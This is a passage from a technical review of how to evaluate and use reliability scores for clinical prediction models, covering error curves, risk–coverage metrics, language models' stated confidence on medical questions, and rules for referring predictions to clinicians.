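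| Displayed score | Error rate, calibrated | Error rate, log-odds doubled | Error rate, log-odds halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 45% | 31% |
| 40% | 30% | 40% | 16% |
| 60% | 20% | 33% | 6% |
| 80% | 10% | 25% | 1% |
| Patients scoring above 80% | 40% | 68% | 6% |

If a paper reported the three versions as three models, their AUCs and balanced accuracies would be identical, but a clinician who trusted scores of 80% would face very different error rates. The last column also shows that the error curve can reach low error rates at middling scores without any gain in discrimination.

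Models with different AUCs can also have identical error curves. When van Dalen halved the evenly spread risks, so that they ran from 0 to 50%, the AUC dropped from 0.83 to 0.72, or from good to moderate discrimination by the usual labels. At a threshold of 50%, the reliability score |2p − 1| is still spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and its error rate is still (1 − score)/2, so the overall error rate remains 25%.

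Balanced accuracy is no better a guide to the error curve, because it describes a single threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the calibrated two-group model with an AUC of 0.90 has a sensitivity and specificity of 82%. At 10%, sensitivity rises to 98% and specificity falls to 38%, so balanced accuracy drops to 68%. The AUC stays the same, but the error curve changes because everyone with a risk above 10% is now classified as positive. Of the patients with a score of 40%, half have a risk of 30% and half a risk of 70%, so positive predictions are wrong for 70% of the first half and 30% of the second. The average error rate is 50%, and it is the same at every score below 80%, so a patient with a score of 75% is as likely to be misclassified as one with a score of 40%.

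### One number for all cut-offs

A hospital has to choose a cut-off above which it accepts predictions, but researchers who compare scores often want a measure that covers every possible cut-off. Suppose a score ranks the predictions for ten patients from most to least reliable, and the third and tenth predictions are wrong.

| Predictions accepted | Wrong among them | Error rate among those accepted | Accepted and wrong, as a share of all ten |
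|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 10% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | 1 | 17% | 10% |
| 7 | 1 | 14% | 10% |
| 8 | 1 | 13% | 10% |
| 9 | 1 | 11% | 10% |
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 20% |

Failure AUROC is the ROC AUC of the reliability score for telling correct predictions from wrong ones. The two wrong and eight correct predictions form 16 pairs of one wrong and one correct prediction. The error in tenth place ranks below all eight correct predictions, and the error in third place ranks below two. The score therefore orders 10 pairs correctly, which gives a failure AUROC of 10/16 = 0.625.

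Coverage is the share of predictions accepted. The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which the study of Parkinsonian disorders also used, is the average of the third column, 0.153. A perfect ranking would put the two errors in ninth and tenth place and have an AURC of 0.031. Subtracting this from 0.153 gives the excess AURC, 0.122.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC), which uses the last column. The AUGRC is the share of all patients who are both accepted and misclassified, averaged over every level of coverage. In *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, Kuboyama (2026) joins the points with straight lines, so an error in position k among n patients adds (n − k + ½)/n². The two errors add 0.075 and 0.005, giving an AUGRC of 0.08.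 Averaging the last column gives 0.09 instead, and Kuboyama warns that the choice between these methods can change which of two models scores better.

Now suppose another score puts the same two errors in sixth and seventh place.

| Measure | Errors 3rd and 10th | Errors 6th and 7th | Errors 9th and 10th (perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure AUROC | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1 |
| AURC | 0.153 | 0.112 | 0.031 |
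| Excess AURC | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0 |
| AUGRC | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

AURC favours the second score because it heavily penalizes errors near the top of the ranking. An error in third place counts as one wrong prediction out of three, then one out of four, and so on. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) show in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* that the weight of an error in a large population is −ln(q), where q is the share of patients ranked at least as high, so the weight has no upper limit. They also show that estimates of AURC from small samples are generally biased, but the bias disappears as the sample grows.

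Traub and colleagues consider this weighting a flaw. On a standard set of small photographs, one method had a more accurate model and a better ranking than another but a worse AURC, because of a few confident errors on ambiguous or wrongly labelled photographs. Wrong reference diagnoses could distort a clinical comparison in the same way. When the researchers compared 13 scores on six image datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets.

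Whether the weighting is a flaw depends on the use. A clinic that plans to accept only the top third of predictions should care a great deal about an error ranked third, but AUGRC scores that ranking no worse than one with its errors in the middle. The error rate at the planned coverage is a more direct measure for this clinic. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) notes that a method can have the better area because it does well at 50–70% coverage and still be worse at 80%.

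### Accuracy mixed with score quality

AURC and AUGRC both improve when the model makes fewer errors, even if the score ranks them no better. Traub and colleagues intended this for AUGRC, and they give the relationship exactly:

AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + (1 − accuracy)²/2

For the ten patients, the AUGRC is 0.375 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.08. If two scores are attached to the same predictions, accuracy is fixed, so AUGRC and failure AUROC must rank the scores in the same order. Reporting both metrics in that case does not provide an independent check.

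Excess AURC still depends on the model's accuracy, although it was meant to remove that effect. In a large sample, a score that ranks patients at random has an AURC equal to the error rate, e, and an excess AURC of −(1 − e) × ln(1 − e). This is 0.18 for a model with 20% errors and 0.05 for one with 5%, so the same random ranking looks much better with the more accurate model.

Failure AUROC passes this test, since a random ranking gets 0.5 with any model. Even so, it isn't independent of the model's discrimination. In the two-group model, the score |2p − 1| has a failure AUROC of:

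½ + (ROC AUC − accuracy) / (2 × accuracy × (1 − accuracy))

| | AUC 0.75 | AUC 0.90 | AUC 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure AUROC | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| AUGRC | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The score is perfectly calibrated and has the same error curve in all three columns. Its failure AUROC rises because a better model spreads the scores out, which makes errors easier to separate from correct predictions. Putting this failure AUROC into the formula for AUGRC leaves only (1 − ROC AUC)/2, so AUGRC here measures only the model's discrimination. These measures can show which of two scores works better on the same predictions, but if a score does better on Breast than on Heart, they can't show whether the difference comes from the score or the model.

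Excess AURC also measures a score against an unrealistic standard, a perfect ranking. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that such a ranking requires identifying every error in advance. In the two-group model with an AUC of 0.90, 82% of predictions are correct, so a perfect ranking could accept 75% of patients without error. The calibrated score has an 11% error rate at that coverage, and no score computed from the same measurement could do better. Part of the excess therefore comes from patients whose outcome the measurement can't predict.

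Even a perfect ranking can't increase the number of correct predictions a model makes. If the model is right for a share p of cases and the clinic accepts a share c, accuracy among the accepted cases can't exceed p/c. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applied this limit to eight small language models that suggest diagnoses. For ultra-rare diseases, the best model put the correct diagnosis first in 4.6% of cases. If a clinic accepted only the top-scoring tenth of that model's suggestions, at least 54% of them would be wrong, however well the score ranked them.

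Rescaling a score can't improve its ranking. When Rabanser and Papernot applied a simple rescaling to the outputs of image classifiers, the confidence values became much better calibrated, but excess AURC hardly changed. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced excess AURC the most. AURC and AUGRC ignore calibration, so they can't replace an error curve.

*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), a study of cervical smears, found that in cross-validation, combining the predictions from five test sets can give a noticeably different AURC from averaging the five sets' AURCs. Each test set's confidence values came from a differently calibrated model, so a value of 0.9 could correspond to a different error rate in each.

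Choosing between scores by AUGRC also takes more confirmed diagnoses than choosing between models by accuracy. A patient who gets the same prediction from two models can't affect which model is more accurate, but can still affect which score has the lower AUGRC, because the two scores may rank that prediction differently. Kuboyama compared confidence scores for image classifiers on sets of 10,000 cases, and had to reveal 68–91% of the true labels to be certain which score was better.

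None of these measures takes account of how harmful an error is. The AURC is 0.153 whether the error in third place is a missed cancer or an unnecessary biopsy. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 15,000 questions its own penalty for a wrong answer and tested 20 language models on them. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and GPT-5 only 61%, but GPT-5 scored slightly higher once the penalties were included, at 0.735 against 0.730. GPT-5 more often declined to answer questions that had no valid answer. The penalties were based on language models' comparisons of the questions, so the exact scores depend on those judgements. A hospital would have to set its own penalties for missed disease and false alarms before using such a measure.

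## Where a high score does not mean a low error rate

When few patients have the outcome, nearly all the predictions behind an error curve are "no", so the curve mostly describes those. A score can therefore look good overall but give no information about the "yes" predictions.

### A 7% error rate that misses every death

About 7% of the patients in the GRACE registry died within six months, so a program that always predicted survival would be wrong for only about 7% of them but would miss every death.

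The same problem is harder to see in a model that does predict some deaths. In the next table, 70 of 1,000 imaginary patients die.

| Score | All predictions: wrong | Predicted survival: wrong | Predicted death: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 27 of 90 (30%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| 0.5–0.8 | 24 of 200 (12%) | 14 of 180 (8%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Above 0.8 | 19 of 710 (3%) | 14 of 700 (2%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
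| All scores | 70 of 1,000 (7%) | 40 of 940 (4%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |

The overall error rate falls from 30% to 3% as the score rises, but for predictions of death it is 50% at every score. A clinician who used the overall error rate to judge a prediction of death with a score of 0.9 would expect a 3% chance of error, when the true chance is 50%.

The remedy is to draw a separate curve for each predicted class. Clinicians always know which class the model predicted, so they know which curve to use.

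A hospital also needs to count errors by what happened to the patients. Only 2% of the survival predictions with scores above 0.8 are wrong, but the 14 patients wrongly predicted to survive are a fifth of all those who died. If the hospital accepted these predictions without review, it would miss all 14. The share of deaths missed helps the hospital decide whether a cut-off is safe, but it doesn't help to interpret one patient's score, because nobody knows yet whether that patient will die.

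The total in the last row is also misleading. The model has the same 7% error rate as the program that always predicts survival, even though the model identifies 30 of the 70 deaths.

Separate curves require larger studies. Only ten of the 1,000 patients have both a prediction of death and a score above 0.8, and five errors in ten predictions are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 24% to 76%. A study would need about 10,000 patients to collect 100 such predictions.

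### Rare conditions in intensive care

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested referral on 25 conditions in intensive care patients, including kidney failure and coronary artery disease. Their main model, MedFuse, combines a patient's records with a chest X-ray. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is highest at a predicted risk of 50%, and removed the most uncertain predictions in steps. At each step they calculated the ROC AUC among the remaining patients. The area under this curve is the selective AUROC, in effect an average over all levels of coverage.

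The calibration error in the table is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, in percentage points. All values are averages over the 25 conditions.

| Model | ROC AUC, all patients | Selective AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.681 | 0.625 | 1.4 |
| X-ray only | 0.654 | 0.643 | 9.4 |
| MedFuse | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.1 |
| MedFuse with temperature scaling | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.0 |
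| MedFuse with rare positives up-weighted | 0.742 | 0.764 | 4.9 |

Selective AUROC is lower than ordinary AUROC for all three basic models, even though referring the least certain predictions should leave the model with easier patients. Lechuga López and colleagues attribute this to miscalibration that differs by class. MedFuse's calibration error averaged 49 points among patients who had the condition and 9 points among those who didn't, a difference that isn't visible in the overall figure of 2.1.

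Those two numbers are weaker evidence of miscalibration than they appear, because the paper's formal definition conditions on the predicted class but its estimate groups patients by their true class. Even a perfectly calibrated model does badly on that measure. Suppose 7% of patients have a condition and the model gives everyone a risk of 7%. Its overall calibration error is zero, but the gap between observed frequency and predicted risk is 93 points among patients who have the condition (100% against 7%) and 7 points among the others. MedFuse's errors for one of the 25 conditions were close to this pattern, at 1.1 points overall, 89.6 among patients with the condition and 7.2 among those without it.

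A large gap among patients with the condition means that the model assigns most of them a low risk and so confidently classifies them as not having it. That is a serious failure, but poor discrimination can cause it without any miscalibration. Lechuga López and colleagues also found that conditions with a larger gap had a lower selective AUROC, a correlation that weak discrimination would also produce.

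### Does a lower AUROC mean more misclassifications?

Removing uncertain patients can lower selective AUROC even as it lowers the misclassification rate. When a condition is rare, nearly all predicted risks are below 50%, so the patients with the highest entropy are those with the highest predicted risks. Referring them therefore removes the sick patients whom the model ranked best.

Suppose a calibrated model assigns a risk of 2% to 600 patients, 10% to 300 and 40% to 100. At a threshold of 50%, it predicts "no" for everyone. The clinic then refers the 100 patients with a 40% risk because their predictions are the most uncertain.

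Up-weighting makes errors on rare positives count for more during training, which raises the predicted risks. In the last column of the next table, the odds are eight times as high, so the three risks become 14%, 47% and 84%. The middle group now has the most uncertain predictions, so the clinic refers 100 patients from that group instead.

| | All 1,000 patients | 900 accepted, calibrated risks | 900 accepted, raised risks |
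|---|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Sick patients missed | 82 | 42 | 32 |
| False alarms | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Misclassification rate | 8.2% | 4.7% | 10.2% |

With calibrated risks, referral nearly halves the misclassification rate even though the ROC AUC drops from 0.81 to 0.70. With raised risks, the ROC AUC among accepted patients is higher, but there are more than twice as many errors. Raising the risks may still be better for patients, because it misses 10 fewer who are sick and correctly identifies 40 others. A hospital can judge that only if it sees false negatives and false positives separately.

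This probably explains much of the MedFuse result. Up-weighting raised selective AUROC from 0.705 to 0.764 but more than doubled the overall calibration error. Temperature scaling divides all log-odds by the same number, which left selective AUROC unchanged because patients stay in the same order of uncertainty. Lechuga López and colleagues describe the gains from up-weighting as modest and rarely statistically significant for individual conditions. They evaluated referral with ranking measures and did not count misclassifications, so a selective AUROC of 0.705 doesn't show that the accepted predictions contained more errors.

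*AUC-based Selective Classification* (Pugnana and Ruggieri, 2022) shows that to raise the ROC AUC, a model should leave out patients in a band of risks that depends on prevalence. The band's upper limit is the percentile equal to the ROC AUC times the share of patients without the condition. In the example, this is 0.81 × 0.918, or the 74th percentile, which falls in the group with a 10% risk. Selecting by entropy leaves out the group with a 40% risk instead, so the drop in ROC AUC isn't surprising.

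Balanced accuracy and AUC can also improve together. In *Robust multicentre detection and classification of colorectal liver metastases on CT*, the 80% of patients with the most certain predictions had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUC of 0.90. For the other 20%, balanced accuracy was 0.51, about the same as guessing, and the AUC was 0.74.

### Patients unlike those in the training data

An error curve describes the patients it came from, and distribution shift can make it wrong for others. Suppose 7% of patients die at the hospital that produced the curve and 20% die at another hospital that uses it. If the patients who die have the same characteristics at both hospitals, and so do the survivors, the odds of death for a given prediction are 3.3 times as high at the second hospital. A prediction of survival that was wrong 2% of the time at the first hospital is wrong 6% of the time at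 the second, and a prediction of death that was wrong 50% of the time is wrong 23% of the time. The second hospital can correct for this if it knows its own death rate, but counting errors among its own patients is safer.

Shift can also bring in patients unlike any in the training data. A logistic regression trained only on adults can give a five-year-old a risk of 1%, and a clinician cannot tell from that number that the training data included no children.

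*Evaluation of Predictive Reliability to Foster Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues, 2024) presents relAI, which is designed to catch such patients and uses two additional models to apply the density and local fit principles. For density, relAI flags a prediction as unreliable if the average squared difference between the patient's measurements and an autoencoder's reconstruction of them exceeds a threshold.

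For local fit, the developers build a proxy model in four steps:

1. Create artificial patients by adding random noise to the training patients' measurements.
2. Choose the lowest local accuracy that counts as acceptable.
3. Label each artificial patient "reliable" if the original model reaches that accuracy on the nearest training patients, and "unreliable" otherwise.
4. Train a new classifier to predict these labels.

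The hospital needs only the finished autoencoder and proxy model. Both thresholds are choices, and stricter ones flag more patients.

Peracchio and colleagues first tested relAI on simulated data with two measurements per case. They trained a random forest on 800 cases, then gave it a test set that included 1,200 cases from a shifted cluster. relAI's density check flagged 938 of the 1,200 (78%), and the rest lay in a region that also contained training cases.

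The reported ROC AUCs are identical to the balanced accuracies, which happens when ROC AUC is calculated from yes-or-no predictions. In that case the Brier score equals the misclassification rate, so the error rates can be read from the reported Brier scores.

| Simulated test set | Predictions rated reliable | Predictions rated unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.856 | 0.682 |
| Misclassification rate | 6.5% | 32% |
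| Positive predictions that were wrong | 16% | 29% |
| Positive cases missed | 26% | 37% |

The difference in balanced accuracy was 0.174 for relAI, compared with 0.059 for a method based on the classifier's own uncertainty and 0.052 for the group's earlier method, which needs the training data. This test favoured relAI because the simulation contained the two problems that relAI detects. Even so, a quarter of the positive cases among the reliable predictions were missed. The misclassification rate for these predictions was only 6.5% because only about 16% of them were for positive cases.

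### Which patients does relAI flag?

The second test was to predict whether disability would worsen in patients with multiple sclerosis. Peracchio and colleagues created a shift by training on 193 patients diagnosed within 500 days of their first symptoms, while 165 of the 202 test patients had waited longer. They withheld the time from first symptoms to diagnosis from both the classifier and the autoencoder to find out whether relAI could detect the shift from other characteristics.

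Using only the density check, relAI flagged 140 of the 202 patients. Their median delay was 1,476 days, against 870 for the other 62. The difference is statistically significant, but the flags were only loosely related to whether a patient's delay resembled those in the training group. The quartiles imply that at most 16 of the 62 unflagged patients had a delay within 500 days, as in the training group. relAI therefore flagged at least 21 of the 37 patients with such delays (57%) and at most 119 of the 165 with longer ones (72%).

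The flags were also unequal across groups of patients.

| Group | Flagged as unreliable |
|---|---|
| Lives in a town | 58 of 108 (54%) |
| Lives in a rural area | 56 of 65 (86%) |
| Lives in a city | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Women | 92 of 141 (65%) |
| Men | 48 of 61 (79%) |
| Multiple sclerosis began in childhood | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| Caucasian | 135 of 197 (69%) |
| Hispanic or Black African | 5 of 5 (100%) |

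The difference by residence is far too large to be chance. The result for ethnicity is much less certain. relAI flagged 140 patients, including all five non-Caucasian patients, but a random selection of 140 would include all five about 16% of the time. Such a pattern would be unsurprising, though, if non-Caucasian patients were rare in the autoencoder's training data.

Whether unequal flagging is justified depends on the error rates. If the model makes more mistakes for rural patients, a flag protects them and shows developers whose data to collect. If it doesn't, the flag only deprives them of a tool that works. relAI's density check can't distinguish these cases because it measures how familiar a patient's data is, not how often the model is wrong. Peracchio and colleagues report that the classifier performed poorly on the whole test set and considerably better on the unflagged patients,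 but that comparison doesn't show whether the model makes more mistakes for any particular group. The published version (Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues, 2025, in *RelAI*) again reports higher accuracy for reliable predictions, and it associates reliability with sex, residence and eye symptoms.

Rabanser and Papernot warn that any system that can decline to predict may refer some groups disproportionately often. They add that an institution could use uncertainty as a pretext for not serving people it would rather avoid. Both problems are visible only if a hospital reports, for each group, the share of patients flagged and the error rate.

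Measuring how familiar an input is may add nothing when the data have not shifted. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared several scores on 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, 708 of which a neural network had misclassified. One score was the distance, in the network's internal features, between an image and the average of the correctly classified images of its predicted class.

| Score | Failure AUROC |
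|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.923 |
| Entropy | 0.923 |
| Distance | 0.822 |
| Probability and entropy combined | 0.924 |
| Probability, entropy and distance combined | 0.881 |

Adding distance made the ranking worse and reduced the number of predictions the system could accept. When the cut-off was set using 1,000 labelled images and the error rate had to stay below 5% with high confidence, the system accepted 85% of the test images using entropy and 81% using the three-part score. With 250 labelled images, no cut-off for the three-part score met the requirement. Gogulapati suggests that the fitting method may be partly responsible, since logistic regression is designed to produce accurate probabilities, not the best ranking. The Support Reliability Score had the same difficulty.

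This result doesn't contradict relAI's. ShiftGuard's experiments used only images from the same source as the training data, with one network, one training run and a deliberately simple distance measure. Together, the two studies plausibly suggest that a hospital should use the model's own probability to find borderline patients and a separate familiarity check to find patients unlike those in the training data. Combining the two into one score can hide whether a patient is borderline or unfamiliar.

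### A language model's stated confidence

A language model can answer a clinical question and, when prompted, state the probability that its answer is correct. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) tested this in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on 1,373 medical examination questions, 500 questions about research abstracts and 915 difficult diagnostic cases, all multiple-choice. The counts below are calculated from their percentages for the model at its default reasoning level.

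| Stated probability | Examination questions: wrong | Research abstracts: wrong | Diagnostic cases: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | 24 of 37 (65%) | 32 of 59 (54%) | 57 of 118 (48%) |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 33 of 56 (59%) | 25 of 70 (36%) | 46 of 146 (32%) |
| 0.9 or more | 180 of 1,280 (14%) | 52 of 371 (14%) | 58 of 651 (9%) |

Errors become less common as the stated probability rises, but the probabilities are badly calibrated. If they were well calibrated, 10% to 20% of the answers in the middle row would be wrong, but 32% to 59% are. On the examination questions, the model gave 93% of its answers a probability of at least 0.9. Someone who rechecked every answer below 0.9 would find only 57 of the 237 errors.

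Most of those errors came from questions that had no answer. For 162 of the examination questions, the correct option was "I don't know or cannot answer", and 100 of these concerned an organ that doesn't exist. GPT-6 Sol chose that option for 14 of the 162. The other 148 account for 62% of its errors. On the 1,096 questions with an ordinary correct answer, it was wrong only 5% of the time. The prompt didn't warn that some questions might be unanswerable. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho note that in an earlier study such warnings raised the older GPT-4o's success on these questions from 4% to about half.

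Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested the same weakness by replacing the correct option in 500 questions with "insufficient information". The five models, the newest being GPT-5, varied widely in how often they chose that option, and some kept selecting wrong answers with high confidence. A patient's record can similarly lack the decisive test result, so a benchmark in which every question has an answer probably makes stated confidence look safer than it is.

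The same stated probability can mean very different error rates in different tasks. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), GPT-6 Sol answered 172 questions. Of its answers, 170 passed the study's confidence cut-off, and all of those were correct. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six older models 100 questions in each of 20 specialties. The average calibration error was 4 percentage points for skin diseases and 14 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. An error curve from one specialty may therefore be wrong for another, though the researchers didn't control for the difficulty of the questions.

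The error rate at a given score also depends on the model. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, tested 13 models that assign a probability to each option without writing any text, using the same 1,273 questions. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.90, the error rate ranged from 1.7% to 12.8% across models.

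Part of the measured error can come from the reference diagnosis. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) compared three inexpensive models with panels of dermatologists on 78 hard cases and found the models' confidence ratings poorly calibrated. But a dermatologist's first choice matched the consensus of two colleagues only 29% of the time, the same rate as the best model. When experts disagree this much, a confident answer scored as wrong may be correct.

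Asking a model the same question repeatedly is another way to measure its confidence, and it has a similar weakness. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 200 radiology questions to 34 models and scored confidence by how consistently each model answered. Average confidence was 95% for correct answers and 88% for wrong answers that could seriously harm a patient. Giving the models a short explanation written by a clinician who knew the correct answer cut the share of harmful, confident errors from 8.0% to 1.6%. No clinic has such explanations in advance, so this reduction is an upper limit on what better information could do. When the models instead received a report from an automated multi-step search of a radiology reference site, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 78.1%, but the share of harmful,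 confident errors stayed at 8.0%.

Language models' overconfidence is also easier to correct than their ranking of answers from most to least likely to be right. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), temperature scaling removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error of two small models. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) used Spanish medical examinations to compare a general model with a version tuned for medicine. The medical version had a lower calibration error, but its confidence scores were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

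Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho compared GPT-6 Sol with Jev, one of the models that assign probabilities directly, and also found that a better-calibrated model's confident answers were not necessarily more accurate. On the examination questions, Jev's calibration error was 6 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol's was 15, but about 94% of the more confident half of each model's answers were correct. On the diagnostic cases, 24% of the answers to which Jev gave a probability of at least 0.9 were wrong, and no cut-off could correct for this because its probabilities ranked those answers poorly.

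## Choosing which predictions to refer to a clinician

A hospital that knows its model's error rate at each reliability score still has to decide which predictions to refer. Referral replaces the model's prediction with a clinician's judgement, which takes time and can also be wrong.

### The referral rule

A hospital should refer a patient when:

Model's expected cost of error > clinician's expected cost of error + cost of review

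Both expected losses must be calculated for the same kind of patient, such as those with similar scores. If all errors are equally harmful and review adds no loss of its own, the rule compares two error rates. Suppose 1,000 patients fall into three score bands, and a clinician has judged all of them without seeing the model's predictions.

| Score band | Patients | Model's errors | Clinician's errors |
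|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 12 (2%) | 36 (6%) |
| Middle | 300 | 36 (12%) | 42 (14%) |
| Low | 100 | 42 (42%) | 35 (35%) |

The clinician also finds patients with low reliability scores difficult, but makes fewer errors on them than the model does. The model is better in the other two bands.

| Patients referred | Reviews | Total errors | Error rate among accepted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
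| None | 0 | 12 + 36 + 42 = 90 | 9.0% |
| Low band | 100 | 12 + 36 + 35 = 83 | 5.3% |
| Low and middle bands | 400 | 12 + 42 + 35 = 89 | 2.0% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 36 + 42 + 35 = 113 | No predictions accepted |

Referring only the low band gives the fewest errors. Adding the middle band takes 300 more reviews and causes six more errors. Referring everyone causes more errors than referring nobody.

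A low score justifies referral only if the clinician makes fewer errors than the model on those patients. The model is wrong for 42% of patients in the low band. If the clinician were wrong for 50% of them, referring these patients would raise the total number of errors from 90 to 98.

The error rate among accepted predictions leaves out the clinician's errors, so a hospital can't use it to tell whether referring more patients reduces total errors. The rate keeps falling as referrals increase, even when total errors rise. Summary measures of risk and coverage have the same limitation.

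Review time can also change the decision. Referring the low band prevents seven errors but takes 100 reviews, so it is worthwhile only if preventing one error is worth more than about 14 reviews. If clinicians have time for only some of the reviews, they should start with the patients for whom they improve most on the model, who may not be those with the lowest scores.

A difference of seven errors among 100 patients could easily be chance. If the model and the clinician make their errors independently, a study needs about 750 low-scoring patients for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 42% and 35%. In this example, the study would need about 7,500 patients in all.

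### When a missed disease costs more

The decision can reverse when some errors do more harm than others. The next table splits the same errors into missed disease and false alarms, with nine points for each missed disease and one for each false alarm. ADNEX's 10% threshold implies this ratio.

| Score band | Model: missed, false alarms | Clinician: missed, false alarms | Model's cost | Clinician's cost |
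|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4, 8 | 3, 33 | 44 | 60 |
| Middle | 16, 20 | 6, 36 | 164 | 90 |
| Low | 12, 30 | 20, 15 | 138 | 195 |

Now the hospital should refer the middle band and keep the model's predictions for the low band. In the low band, the clinician makes fewer errors than the model but misses eight more sick patients. The hospital can't do this by referring everyone below a single cut-off score, because any cut-off that includes the middle band also includes the low band.

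As with error curves, the hospital should treat each predicted class separately. If a wrong "no" costs 9 points and a wrong "yes" costs 1, a "no" that is wrong 2% of the time has an expected cost of 0.18 points, more than the 0.15 points for a "yes" that is wrong 15% of the time. To compare either prediction with a clinician's decision, the hospital needs both of the clinician's error rates, because the clinician could make either kind of error.

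### Referral tests without a clinician

Many studies of referral measure only the accepted predictions. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* compared one neural network with the average of two networks on 917 stored images of cervical cells. The researchers accepted predictions in order of confidence, starting with the highest.

| | Single network | Average of two |
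|---|---|---|
| Coverage before the first error | 18.3% | 72.8% |
| Errors on all 917 images | 31 | 25 |
| Abnormal cells missed | 10 | 14 |
| False alarms | 21 | 11 |

Averaging made the ranking much better, but coverage before the first error is a fragile measure because it depends on where a single image ranks. The researchers found that point from the test results and warn against treating it as a clinically validated cut-off. Averaging also missed more abnormal cells. If a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm, the errors without referral total 137 points for the averaged predictions and 111 for the single network.

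No cytologist took part in the test. At 72.8% coverage, a cytologist would have to read about 250 images, including all 25 that the averaged networks got wrong. Referral would reduce total errors only if the cytologist misread fewer than 25 of those images, or under 10%. About three quarters of the images in the test were also abnormal, unlike in screening.

A second opinion isn't the only possible response to an unreliable prediction. Wei, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SGC-RML*, present a system for Parkinson's disease that chooses among four actions. It checks each case in a fixed order:

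1. If the recording is poor or incomplete, ask for a new one ("reacquire").
2. If the data are unlike those the model knows, send the case to a clinician ("refer").
3. If the prediction is too uncertain, withhold it ("abstain").
4. Otherwise, give the prediction ("predict").

Wei and colleagues set the cut-offs from percentiles of the scores in a validation set and kept them fixed. They applied the system to existing smartwatch recordings from 419 people. The model had to classify each person as having Parkinson's disease, having another disorder or being healthy. The error counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

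| Action | Share of people | Accuracy | Approximate errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | 61.8% | 77.2% | 59 |
| Abstain | 8.4% | 68.6% | 11 |
| Reacquire | 15.5% | 60.0% | 26 |
| Refer | 14.3% | 53.3% | 28 |
| All | 100% | 70.4% | 124 |

The accepted predictions were more accurate than the rest, but they still contained almost half of all the errors. Wei and colleagues report that the system's result lies on the ordinary risk–coverage curve, so using several signals apparently didn't make the accepted predictions more accurate than a single ranking would at the same coverage. Any benefit would have to come from the different actions, which the study didn't test, since nobody made new recordings and no neurologist assessed the referred cases.

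### Comparisons with recorded human decisions

CoDoC, short for Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow, comes closer to the referral rule because it learns from both the model's errors and the clinicians'. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, designed it to work with a finished diagnostic model that nobody can alter. It has four steps:

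1. For a set of past patients, collect the model's output, the clinicians' decision and the confirmed diagnosis.
2. Choose how much weight to give sensitivity relative to specificity.
3. Estimate how often the model and the clinicians are right at each level of the model's output, smoothing the estimates so that a few cases can't dominate.
4. Refer new patients whose output falls in a range where the clinicians have the advantage.

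The smoothing matters when data are scarce. With few past patients, many cut-offs produce the same results on those patients but different results on new ones. Dvijotham and colleagues found that CoDoC performed better than a direct search for the best cut-offs when there were fewer than 1,000 past cases, and about as well on large datasets.

CoDoC was tested on stored mammograms from the UK and the US and on chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh. Each cell in the table gives sensitivity, then specificity.

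| Test | Clinicians alone | Model alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, two readers | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 68.3%, 96.9% |
| US mammograms, same model | 50.0%, 88.0% | 48.3%, 86.3% | 50.0%, 91.2% |
| US mammograms, another model | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% | 96.7%, 90.9% |
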